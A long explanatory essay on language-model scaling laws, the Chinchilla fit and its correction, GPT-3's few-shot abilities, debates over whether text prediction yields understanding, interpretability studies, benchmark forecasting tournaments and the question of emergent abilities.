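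DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and his colleagues then predicted that the best model for the same compute would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. To test this, they trained one with 70 billion on 1.4 trillion tokens. This model, Chinchilla, scored 67.6% on MMLU, the test of 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four.

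This is good evidence because the prediction came before the training run. But it is only one comparison at that scale, and the team had changed a few other things, including the optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters). Chinchilla was also trained on four times as much text, which made it more likely that its training data included test material.

Their fitted formula shows where Gopher went wrong:

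L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second is the loss added by a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited data.

| Model | Floor | Cost of limited parameters | Cost of limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
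| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

By cutting the parameters to a quarter, Hoffmann's team lost 0.03. They gained almost three times as much from the extra data.

### A mistake in the formula

The numbers in this formula were themselves slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph. When they fitted the same kind of formula to these points, they got:

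L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

They found two reasons for the difference. The published exponent of 0.28 had been rounded from 0.2849, which alone inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program also averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that it stopped before finding the best fit. One of the Hoffmann paper's lead authors confirmed this.

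The same bug made the original margins of error implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such narrow margins would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500.

For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97, close to the original 1.94. But the formulas differ on how much further the loss can fall, with Chinchilla 0.25 above the floor in the original and only 0.16 above it in the corrected version. Two formulas can agree closely where there are data and still imply different limits to scaling.

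The correction strengthened the main conclusion. The faulty fit implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods and Chinchilla. The corrected fit implies about 20, in line with all three. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* also found that the advice holds under various changes to the method. Fitting these formulas still involves some guesswork. The standard procedure starts from 4,500 combinations of values and keeps the best result, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) points out that these starting points are chosen entirely by rule of thumb.

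### GPT-3 and tasks without training

OpenAI built GPT-3 using the earlier approach, before Hoffmann corrected it. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens only to predict the next token.

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead put an instruction, sometimes with worked examples, in the text GPT-3 was to continue, and left its parameters unchanged. They called this "zero-shot" with only an instruction, "one-shot" with one example, and "few-shot" with as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100.

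On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score matched or beat those of all fine-tuned systems that also had to answer from memory. On CoQA, which tests whether a system can answer a series of questions about a passage, GPT-2 had scored 55 out of 100, and GPT-3 scored 81.5 without examples. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, GPT-2 had scored 4%. GPT-3 scored 14.6% without examples and 29.9% with 64 examples, according to a comparison by Hoffmann and colleagues.

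GPT-3 could also unscramble words, do three-digit arithmetic, and use an invented word in a sentence after seeing it defined once. Two years earlier, Marcus had said that people could learn an invented word from one definition but deep learning could not. GPT-3 still struggled to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it did poorly on some reading tests. It got 46.8% on the harder part of RACE, a set of multiple-choice questions from English exams in Chinese schools.

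Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, came closest to expecting this. They reasoned that loss falls smoothly with scale and that learning from examples in the prompt depends on many skills stored in the parameters, so this kind of learning might also improve strongly with scale. They trained GPT-3 to test the idea. They predicted the direction correctly, but they gave no number and published the prediction only with the result.

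GPT-3 surprised even enthusiasts of scaling. The essayist Gwern Branwen became the best-known advocate of scaling after arguing in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that neural networks develop new abilities as they absorb more data and compute. He had expected a smaller model than GPT-3 and thought that returns were already starting to diminish. He wrote in the essay that the benefits of scale had continued "as forecasted by OpenAI", but he called the ability to learn from examples unpredicted.

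The essay also wrongly predicted that few organisations would change their research plans because of GPT-3, let alone start an arms race. Within two years, other developers had trained at least four language models with over 100 billion parameters, the largest with 530 billion.

GPT-3 also used 3,640 petaflop-days of compute, by Branwen's figure. That is over a third of the amount at which Kaplan's team had expected their laws to have broken down. Four months earlier, the team had described that point as many orders of magnitude beyond their own small experiments, and OpenAI covered most of those orders of magnitude in one step.

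### Why predicting text might be enough

These results gave new force to an argument that a system can acquire broad competence just by learning to predict text. It runs as follows:

1. People write text, and what they write next depends on facts about the world, on what they want and on how they reason.
2. A network can lower its loss cheaply at first by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. Once it has learned these, most of the remaining improvement must come from words that depend on facts and reasoning, and predicting those well requires a model of the facts and the reasoning.
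3. A large enough network, trained on enough varied text, will find such a model, because finding one lowers its loss.
4. Companies can afford networks that are large enough for this to matter.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and co-author of the GPT-3 paper, illustrated the second step in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. He described a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective announces that he will reveal who committed the crime, and the next word is the name. Predicting that word well requires following the clues. If there are five suspects, a model that can predict only that one of their names comes next gives each a 20% chance, and its error on the word is 1.61. A model that uses the clues to identify the culprit and gives that name a 90% chance has an error of 0.11.

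Branwen offers a mechanism for the third step. Memorising is the easiest way to start, and he guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space it needs for a general method of adding. But there are 810,000 possible sums of two three-digit numbers, and many more with longer numbers. A network trained on a small amount of text will therefore memorise, while one trained on enough arithmetic will do better with the general method. He writes that the simplest model that predicts the data "just is arithmetic". This is plausible, but it assumes that training will find the better solution because it exists. Minsky and Papert had denied that in 1988, when they predicted that training would get stuck.

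The argument also has a more mathematical form, based on the fact that training a model to predict text also trains it to compress text. A compression program gives shorter codes to more probable words. The ideal code for a word with probability p is −log₂(p) bits long, so a word with a 50% chance takes one bit and a word with a 1% chance takes 6.6. As *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains, this is the same quantity as the loss, apart from the unit. A model with a loss of 1.94 per token can therefore store text at about 2.8 bits per token.

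Good compression often depends on knowing what produced the data. An ordinary compression program treats a million digits of pi as random, but someone who recognises them can replace them with a few lines of code. The idea that compression is related to intelligence is older than large language models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces it from Claude Shannon's 1948 work on information to a 1999 proposal to use text compression as an intelligence test and the Hutter Prize of 2006 for compressing Wikipedia.

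Grégoire Delétang and colleagues tested how general this ability is in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023). They used Chinchilla, whose training data was mostly text, to compress pieces of photographs and recordings of speech. Chinchilla reduced the images to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images. It reduced the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. These figures leave out the size of Chinchilla, which is far larger than the files.

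This shows that the patterns a network learns from text can be useful elsewhere, but not that compression requires understanding. Zip programs compress text quite well by finding repeated strings, and nobody thinks they understand it. Predicting and compressing are mathematically the same task, but the second step of the argument also needs the last improvements in that task to come from modelling the world.

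Some critics accept most of this and object only to the fourth step. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, a blogger on the forum LessWrong observes that a result about what a perfect predictor could do cannot be used to predict when an affordable model will get close enough. According to the blogger, enthusiasts were optimistic mainly because GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2. That is a fair criticism of the case as it stood after GPT-3, because one large improvement is weak evidence that another will follow.

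### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller attacked an earlier step in the argument. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at noticing patterns. After a while it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place.

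The octopus does well with small talk. Then the islander says that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends to communicate by them. Text contains the words but not the intentions or the things the words refer to, so they conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

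This is mainly an objection to the third step. If they are right, a network trained to predict will find patterns among words, but no amount of scale will turn those patterns into a model of what the words are about.

Bender and Koller also made a testable claim. When GPT-2 failed to complete "Three plus five equals", they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. GPT-3 was doing three-digit arithmetic the same year. They had underestimated how much a system can learn from text, and the octopus story may mislead in the same way. The octopus hears only two people chatting, while a language model is trained on a large part of the web, including a good deal about bears and sticks, and can give sensible advice about both. This doesn't refute their claim about meaning, which follows from their definition. Someone who accepts the definition can grant that a model gives excellent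 advice and still deny that it understands any of it, but then the claim can no longer be used to predict what the model will be unable to do.

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Most of the paper is about problems with large models, such as energy use and prejudices absorbed from the web. The phrase in the title describes a system that strings together bits of language according to how they tend to combine, without regard to meaning. They argue that readers supply the meaning, as people naturally do with anything that sounds fluent. They also cite cases where language models did well on tests of understanding by using accidental clues in the questions. This is an objection to the second step, because if shallow clues are enough for good predictions, good predictions are not evidence of a model of the world. The warning was reasonable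 because either shallow clues or a model of the world could explain the same test scores, and researchers had to look inside the networks to tell which was responsible.

### What researchers found inside

Kenneth Li and colleagues did this with a board game in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next move in millions of random games, giving it only the names of the squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training, only about 0.01% of the moves it predicted were illegal.

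A network that only mimics sequences could perhaps do this with a huge collection of rules of thumb. So the researchers trained a second, small network, called a probe, to read the position of the discs from the first network's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a probe of an untrained network. The researchers then changed the internal activity as if a disc had flipped colour, and the network's suggestions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. This second experiment matters more because a probe can find information that a network never uses.

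The network, called Othello-GPT, strongly supports the third step in a very small domain. It was trained only on sequences of symbols, and it built a model of what produced them because the model helped it predict. Bender and Koller could reply that nothing connects this internal board to a real one. But the result shows that such a network can learn more than which symbols tend to follow which.

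Language is much messier than Othello. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, arrived at its answers. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated an internal representation of Texas, then used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The model was therefore combining two facts rather than recalling a memorised answer to the whole question.

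The researchers also looked at how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the approximate size of the answer while another computed the last digit, 5, and the model combined them to get 95. This is partly what Branwen had predicted, since the model uses a method that works for many sums. But it is not the method taught in schools, which the model's reply described when the researchers asked how it had got the answer. They cautioned that their technique gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

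Other experiments count against the third step. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. It gave valid turns nearly every time, but when they reconstructed the street map implied by its answers, they found streets that could not exist. Its performance fell sharply when they forced it to take detours. In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets. The law of gravity implied by its answers was nonsensical and changed from one set of data to another.

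These studies show that networks trained only to predict sometimes build models of what lies behind the data and use them, but can also predict very well without doing so. The third step is therefore true of some networks and some subjects, and we cannot tell which from a low loss alone.

### Loss does not tell you which tasks

This matters for forecasting because scaling laws predict loss. In the detective novel, the model that solves the crime has a loss 1.5 lower on a single word. If the novel is 100,000 words long, that lowers its average loss by 0.000015. Besiroglu's team read their data from colours that were accurate only to about 0.01, so a model could learn to solve every detective novel ever written without a noticeable change in the scaling curve.

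Kaplan and colleagues had seen this problem from the beginning. They compared the fall in loss to economic growth, which can be smooth overall without showing which technologies are behind it, and warned that smooth improvements in loss might hide what look like changes in kind. Branwen made a similar point in the online discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*. He thought the smooth curve was the average of hundreds or thousands of separate abilities, each of which improves suddenly and then levels off, and complained that hardly anybody cares about the number that is easiest to measure.

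The original formula, for example, puts Chinchilla's loss about 0.06 below Gopher's. It does not predict that Chinchilla would score 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU, or that the only four subjects in which it did worse would be college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios.

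## 2021 to 2023: the first forecasts of benchmark scores, and their results

Scaling laws could tell a company what loss to expect from a larger model, but not how well the model would do on a test of algebra or law. Anyone who wanted to know that had to forecast the score directly. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid people to try. He asked for the best score that any system would have reached by 30 June in each of the next four years, on four benchmarks:

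- MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions
- MMLU, the multiple-choice test of 57 subjects
- Something Something v2, in which a system has to recognise what is happening in a short video
- a robustness test based on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in which a system has to label pictures that someone has subtly altered to fool it

The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform where people earn money by stating accurate probabilities. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years. With 60 to 70 participants, that came to about $20 per person for each forecast.

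| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score reached | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecast ranges, which were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. If the ranges had been sound and the four benchmarks independent, the chance of two or more such misses would have been about 5%. But MATH and MMLU both measure language models and their scores tend to rise together, which made two misses somewhat more likely.

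Only the robustness score fell short of its forecast. Steinhardt found this worrying because systems' capabilities were improving faster than expected, while their resistance to being fooled was improving more slowly. But the miss was small and on only one test, and the result was still within the forecasters' range, near the lower end.

MMLU scores rose over several published results. GPT-3 scored about 44%. Gopher reached 60.0% in December 2021, already above the forecast for June 2022, and Chinchilla reached 67.5% in March 2022. Neither model needed any training on the test. The score on MATH, by contrast, rose from 6.9% to 50.3% in a single paper.

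### Why MATH looked out of reach

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, including Steinhardt, collected 12,500 problems for *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). Each problem had a worked solution and a final answer that a program could check. The researchers gave 20 of the problems to each of several university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

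Language models did far worse, and size hardly helped. After extra training on mathematics, GPT-2 scored 5.4% with 0.1 billion parameters and 6.9% with 1.5 billion. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters but without the extra training, scored 5.2%.

Hendrycks and his colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to score 40% on MATH. The two GPT-2 scores are enough to reproduce this figure. A fifteenfold increase in parameters added 1.5 percentage points, so a tenfold increase adds about 1.3. Going from 6.9% to 40% takes 33 points, or about 26 tenfold increases, which would bring 1.5 billion parameters to roughly 10^35. Hendrycks's group concluded that larger models alone would not solve MATH and that researchers would need new algorithms.

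Two other results in the paper look more important now than they did then. Extra training on mathematics made the model with 0.1 billion parameters as good as one 130 times larger without that training, so the right data could make up for a much smaller model. The researchers also had the largest GPT-2 write out its working before it answered. This lowered its score from 6.9% to 5.3%, probably because an early mistake made the later steps wrong too. But they noted that written working might start to help once models made fewer mistakes.

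### How Minerva reached 50%

The model that did it was Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They worked at Google and started from PaLM, a general language model that the company had already trained. They changed three things:

1. They trained PaLM further on scientific papers and on web pages containing formulas, 38.5 billion tokens in all. Programs that collect web text often strip out mathematical notation, and Google's team took care to keep it.
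2. They showed the model four problems with worked solutions before each question, so that it would write out its own steps.
3. They had the largest model solve each problem 64 times and took its most common answer.

The third step works because a problem usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. One attempt will probably fail, but across 64 attempts the right answer will almost always be the most common.

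The scores on MATH show how much each change contributed:

| Parameters | PaLM | After training on mathematics | With the most common of many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

PaLM had 360 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2 but scored only 8.8%. The trend Hendrycks and colleagues had found would have put a model of that size at about 10%. The comparison is rough because the two models were trained differently, but it suggests that Hendrycks and colleagues were right to be pessimistic about scale alone. The forecasts underestimated how much researchers would gain by changing other things. With the right data and repeated attempts, a model with 8 billion parameters scored almost three times as high as PaLM with 540 billion.

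Scale still mattered, because the other changes helped larger models more. Training on mathematics raised the smallest model's score by about 13 points and the largest model's by about 25. Having models write out their working, which had hurt GPT-2's performance, now improved results.

The forecasters could not have read about all of Minerva's methods in August 2021, because the versions of written working and answer-voting that Google used came from papers published in 2022. Predicting Minerva in detail would have required predicting those inventions, but a forecaster could have allowed for inventions in general by giving a much wider range.

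Lewkowycz and colleagues also checked whether Minerva had memorised the answers. They took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model answered correctly and most consistently, searched its web training data for them and found none. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 problems, and the model did not do clearly better on the originals. In a sample of its correct answers, about 8% rested on faulty reasoning, rising to 30% for the hardest problems. These checks make memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of the gain.

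The dramatic result depended on when Google published the Minerva paper. *Language models surprised us* (Ajeya, 2023) dates the paper to 29 June, a day earlier than Steinhardt does. If Google had published it in July, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have counted as too optimistic. The underlying progress was less abrupt than the jump in published scores, because a recent OpenAI model scored 19.1% when Google's team tested it under the same conditions, and nobody had published that result before.

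The Hypermind forecasters' median forecast for MATH in June 2025 was 52%. Steinhardt thought this was wildly optimistic at the time and doubted that his own range would have reached 50%. Minerva came within two points of the median three years early, and the best score was 69.6% by June 2023. By 2025, developers were reporting over 97% on a sample of 500 of the problems. The public forecasting site Metaculus ran its own version of the question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), which closed in June 2025. It had not announced an official answer by that October, but the real figure was clearly far above 52%.

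### A second attempt, after Minerva

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022). He and his research group spent about an hour on them and used several approaches to forecast the MATH score.

One method was to extend the trend. The score had risen by 2.9 points a month since the benchmark appeared. At that rate, it would reach 85% in another year. But scores on other benchmarks had often jumped early and then slowed down, so he guessed that progress would continue at 60% of its previous rate, which gave 71%. He also listed possible improvements, such as a better way of choosing among a model's answers, and estimated what each might add. That also gave 71%. He allowed a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress. After moving his estimate slightly towards the Metaculus forecast, he settled on a median of 73%.

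The result was 69.6%. His median forecast for MMLU was 82%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Both results were well within his ranges. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had.

Hypermind's forecasters again badly underestimated progress on MMLU. In July 2022 their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, which Steinhardt thought was too low. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva scored about 20 points higher on the 19 subjects in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which make up a third of the test. He reasoned that using Minerva for those subjects and Chinchilla for the rest would already have scored 74.2%.

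Steinhardt had also identified most of the reasons MATH scores would improve, though he forgot that larger models would be trained on more data. This is better evidence of skill than the two medians alone, because a forecaster can get the right number for the wrong reasons. Still, he had only two results, both from the same kind of system, and he judged the MATH question himself.

### The 2022 tournament

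The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much broader test that year, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion until 31 October 2022. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that helped others improve theirs. The 172 questions covered subjects including AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change, and 38 of them had known answers by mid-2025.

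Both groups had again expected too little of language models. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that occurred on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of questions about long passages of text:

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The forecasters gave even lower probabilities to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. The experts' record on the three tests is not bad. They gave the results probabilities of 43.5%, 25% and 21%, and events with those probabilities happen often. The superforecasters did worse, but the three results are closely related, so they are weaker evidence than three separate misses would be.

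The superforecasters' first answers on MATH were even worse. They gave only a 5% chance that the best score would pass 55% in 2024, though Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time their forecasts were due. Steinhardt suggests that some may have run out of time. They raised their estimates in the later stages, when at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress.

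It would be easy to conclude that experts are better forecasters than superforecasters, but over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. The questions on climate technology may help to explain why:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
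| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the climate experts did so by more than the superforecasters. AI experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about AI, but there the optimism made their forecasts more accurate.

Neither individual experts nor individual superforecasters beat the no-change and trend baselines over all 38 questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the gap between the two groups.

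The organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on the distant future deserved more trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero. How well someone forecast MATH scores is therefore no reason to give more or less weight to their view on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The test was not very sensitive, however, because many of the resolved questions had nothing to do with AI and the participants did not differ much in accuracy.

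### Was there a general bias against AI progress?

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned the 111 questions for a Metaculus tournament that covered much more than test scores. Prieto found that forecasters' underestimates of benchmark scores cancelled out their overestimates of computing power and the number of research papers. Forecasters also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, though this could have been chance.

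Prieto raises the possibility that AI was improving quickly on tests while the rest of the world responded more slowly than forecasters expected, but doubts that the questions are good enough to establish this. Several questions about computing power concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Some of those machines have none of the graphics processors used to train neural networks. The number of papers published in six months may depend mainly on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 could have had much effect.

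The overestimates of computing power are also weak evidence about how much companies would spend on training. Participants in the 2022 tournament seem to have greatly underestimated such spending. They expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between about $100 million and $180 million, while Ajeya thought the cost would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. According to a comment on her essay, the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion. The discussion probably made their forecasts worse. The arguments for low figures included that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years and that companies were cutting back.

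An earlier review of 64 Metaculus questions about AI, from July 2021, had found weak signs that forecasters expected too much progress. The evidence therefore supports the claim that most forecasters in 2021 and 2022 underestimated how quickly language models would improve on difficult written tests, but not the broader claim that people always underestimate AI. Prieto's finding suggests that the same was true of benchmarks more broadly, though there were exceptions, such as the robustness test.

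### Why the forecasts were too low

The easiest explanation to test is that Hypermind limited the width of people's ranges, which could make a moderate error look extreme. This may have mattered for MMLU, where Lifland thought there was about a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the result inside his range. But he had not used the full width available for MATH, and was fairly sure he would have missed that result anyway. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH scores in 2026, with no limit on the range. They gave only about a one-in-four chance of passing 50% by then, which neither the platform nor low pay can explain.

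People may also have drawn straight lines through S-shaped curves. This was certainly a problem with the estimate of 10^35 parameters. If we extend the odds of a correct answer instead of the percentage, the same two GPT-2 scores imply about 10^19 parameters for a score of 40%. That is sixteen orders of magnitude fewer but still far more than anyone could train, so a better curve would have reduced the error without bringing the estimate close to the correct figure.

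Starting from a MATH score of 6.9%, the Hypermind forecasters gave medians of 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52% for successive years. They expected the odds of a correct answer to roughly double each year, which is how an S-shaped curve begins. The shape was reasonable, but the pace was much too slow, since the actual odds rose almost fourteenfold in the first year.

Knowing more about scaling laws would have helped forecasters predict MMLU scores. Chinchilla set its record because DeepMind had corrected the rule for balancing parameters and data, and Steinhardt attributes GPT-4's score mainly to greater scale. That knowledge would have helped much less with MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues knew the work on scaling laws well and cited it, but when they measured the effect of scale on their own benchmark, they found almost none. Someone who trusted that measurement would have forecast a score well below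 12.7%.

The choice of past cases to compare with probably mattered more. Forecasters who looked at language models' two years of slow progress in mathematics would expect more of the same, but scores on new language benchmarks had jumped early several times. On LAMBADA, for example, where a system must guess the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. On this basis, a score of 50% on MATH was still unlikely, but forecasters should have given it much more than a tiny probability. Steinhardt made this kind of comparison in his more successful 2022 forecast, although by then he had also seen the first jump.

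The choice of tests also made underestimation more likely, because low scores have plenty of room to rise. The two language tests in Steinhardt's contest had much more room than the two vision tests, and forecasters made their largest errors on them. The forecasters knew the starting scores and could have allowed for this, but the choice of tests still limits how far anyone can generalise from their errors.

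MATH may also have been easier than its reputation suggested. Matthew Barnett, who downloaded the problems and commented on Ajeya's essay, believed that many of them, perhaps most, could be solved by routinely applying a formula. He thought the students' scores of 40% to 90% may have reflected the time limit more than the difficulty, since the students had an average of three minutes per problem and had to do every calculation by hand.

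## 2022 to 2025: do abilities appear suddenly?

Minerva's leap on MATH came largely from new methods, so it is weak evidence on whether scale alone produces leaps. Four months earlier, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) had argued that it does, and that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable abilities. The predictable loss makes an expensive training run a safer investment.

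The clearest example of an unpredictable ability in "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (2022) is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the model with 13 billion got 8%, and the model with 175 billion got 80%. On MMLU, Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing gives 25%, while the full model with 280 billion scored 60%. A family of Google models for writing programs barely improved over a hundredfold increase in size, but when the number of parameters then doubled, the share of their programs that worked rose from 6% to 13%.

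Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting performance on a single task to predicting one day's weather, which is harder than predicting the average for a season. But large gaps in size between the models make it hard to tell how sudden the changes were. Accuracy rose from 8% to 80% between the GPT-3 models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained no GPT-3 model between these sizes, so nobody could see whether accuracy jumped at one size or climbed steadily.

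### A definition and a list

Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Plotted against compute, scores stay close to chance up to some threshold and then rise well above it. They added that nobody could have predicted the rise by extending the smaller models' scores. This is a separate claim, because a steep rise can still be predictable.

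Their list gives the scale at which each ability appeared:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Doing better on mathematical word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
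| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots results on a mixed arithmetic test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. GPT-3 models' scores stay near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rise sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Scores for LaMDA, a Google model designed for conversation, do the same at about 10^23 FLOP, roughly five times as much compute.

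Another curve shows scores on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at their largest sizes, around 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Because GPT-3's curve was flat, Brown and colleagues suspected its design, in which the model reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. But more scale was enough for Google's PaLM, which kept the left-to-right design and rose well above chance when Google scaled it from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters.

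The number of parameters at which an ability appears depends on how the model is built and trained, as Wei and colleagues pointed out. On 14 tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. Google researchers found that training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters worse and helped only at around 68 billion. Another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion parameters and a different design.

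### All ten tokens or nothing

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Their paper won an award at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The argument has four steps:

1. As a model family grows, its loss on each token falls smoothly.
2. The chance of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
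3. Many tests count an answer only if every token in it is right. If a model has a chance p of getting each token right, and the errors are independent, its chance of getting all L tokens right is p^L.
4. When L is large, p^L stays close to zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, although nothing abrupt has happened to p.

For an answer of ten tokens, the numbers are:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
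|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Suppose that, under a scaling law, each tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss per token, starting from 0.8. Accuracy on ten-token answers then rises from 0.03% to 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. Someone who saw only the first two scores might well conclude that the models could not do the task.

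Small tests exaggerate how suddenly abilities appear. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of getting none right on a 100-question test, in which case it scores the same as a model with no ability.

Schaeffer and his colleagues admit that errors on successive tokens are not independent, so the formula is approximate. They tested its predictions by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump when the whole answer had to be right, but improved smoothly when the researchers counted the wrong tokens in the same answers. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model sometimes got the whole answer right. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer, roughly as the formula predicts.

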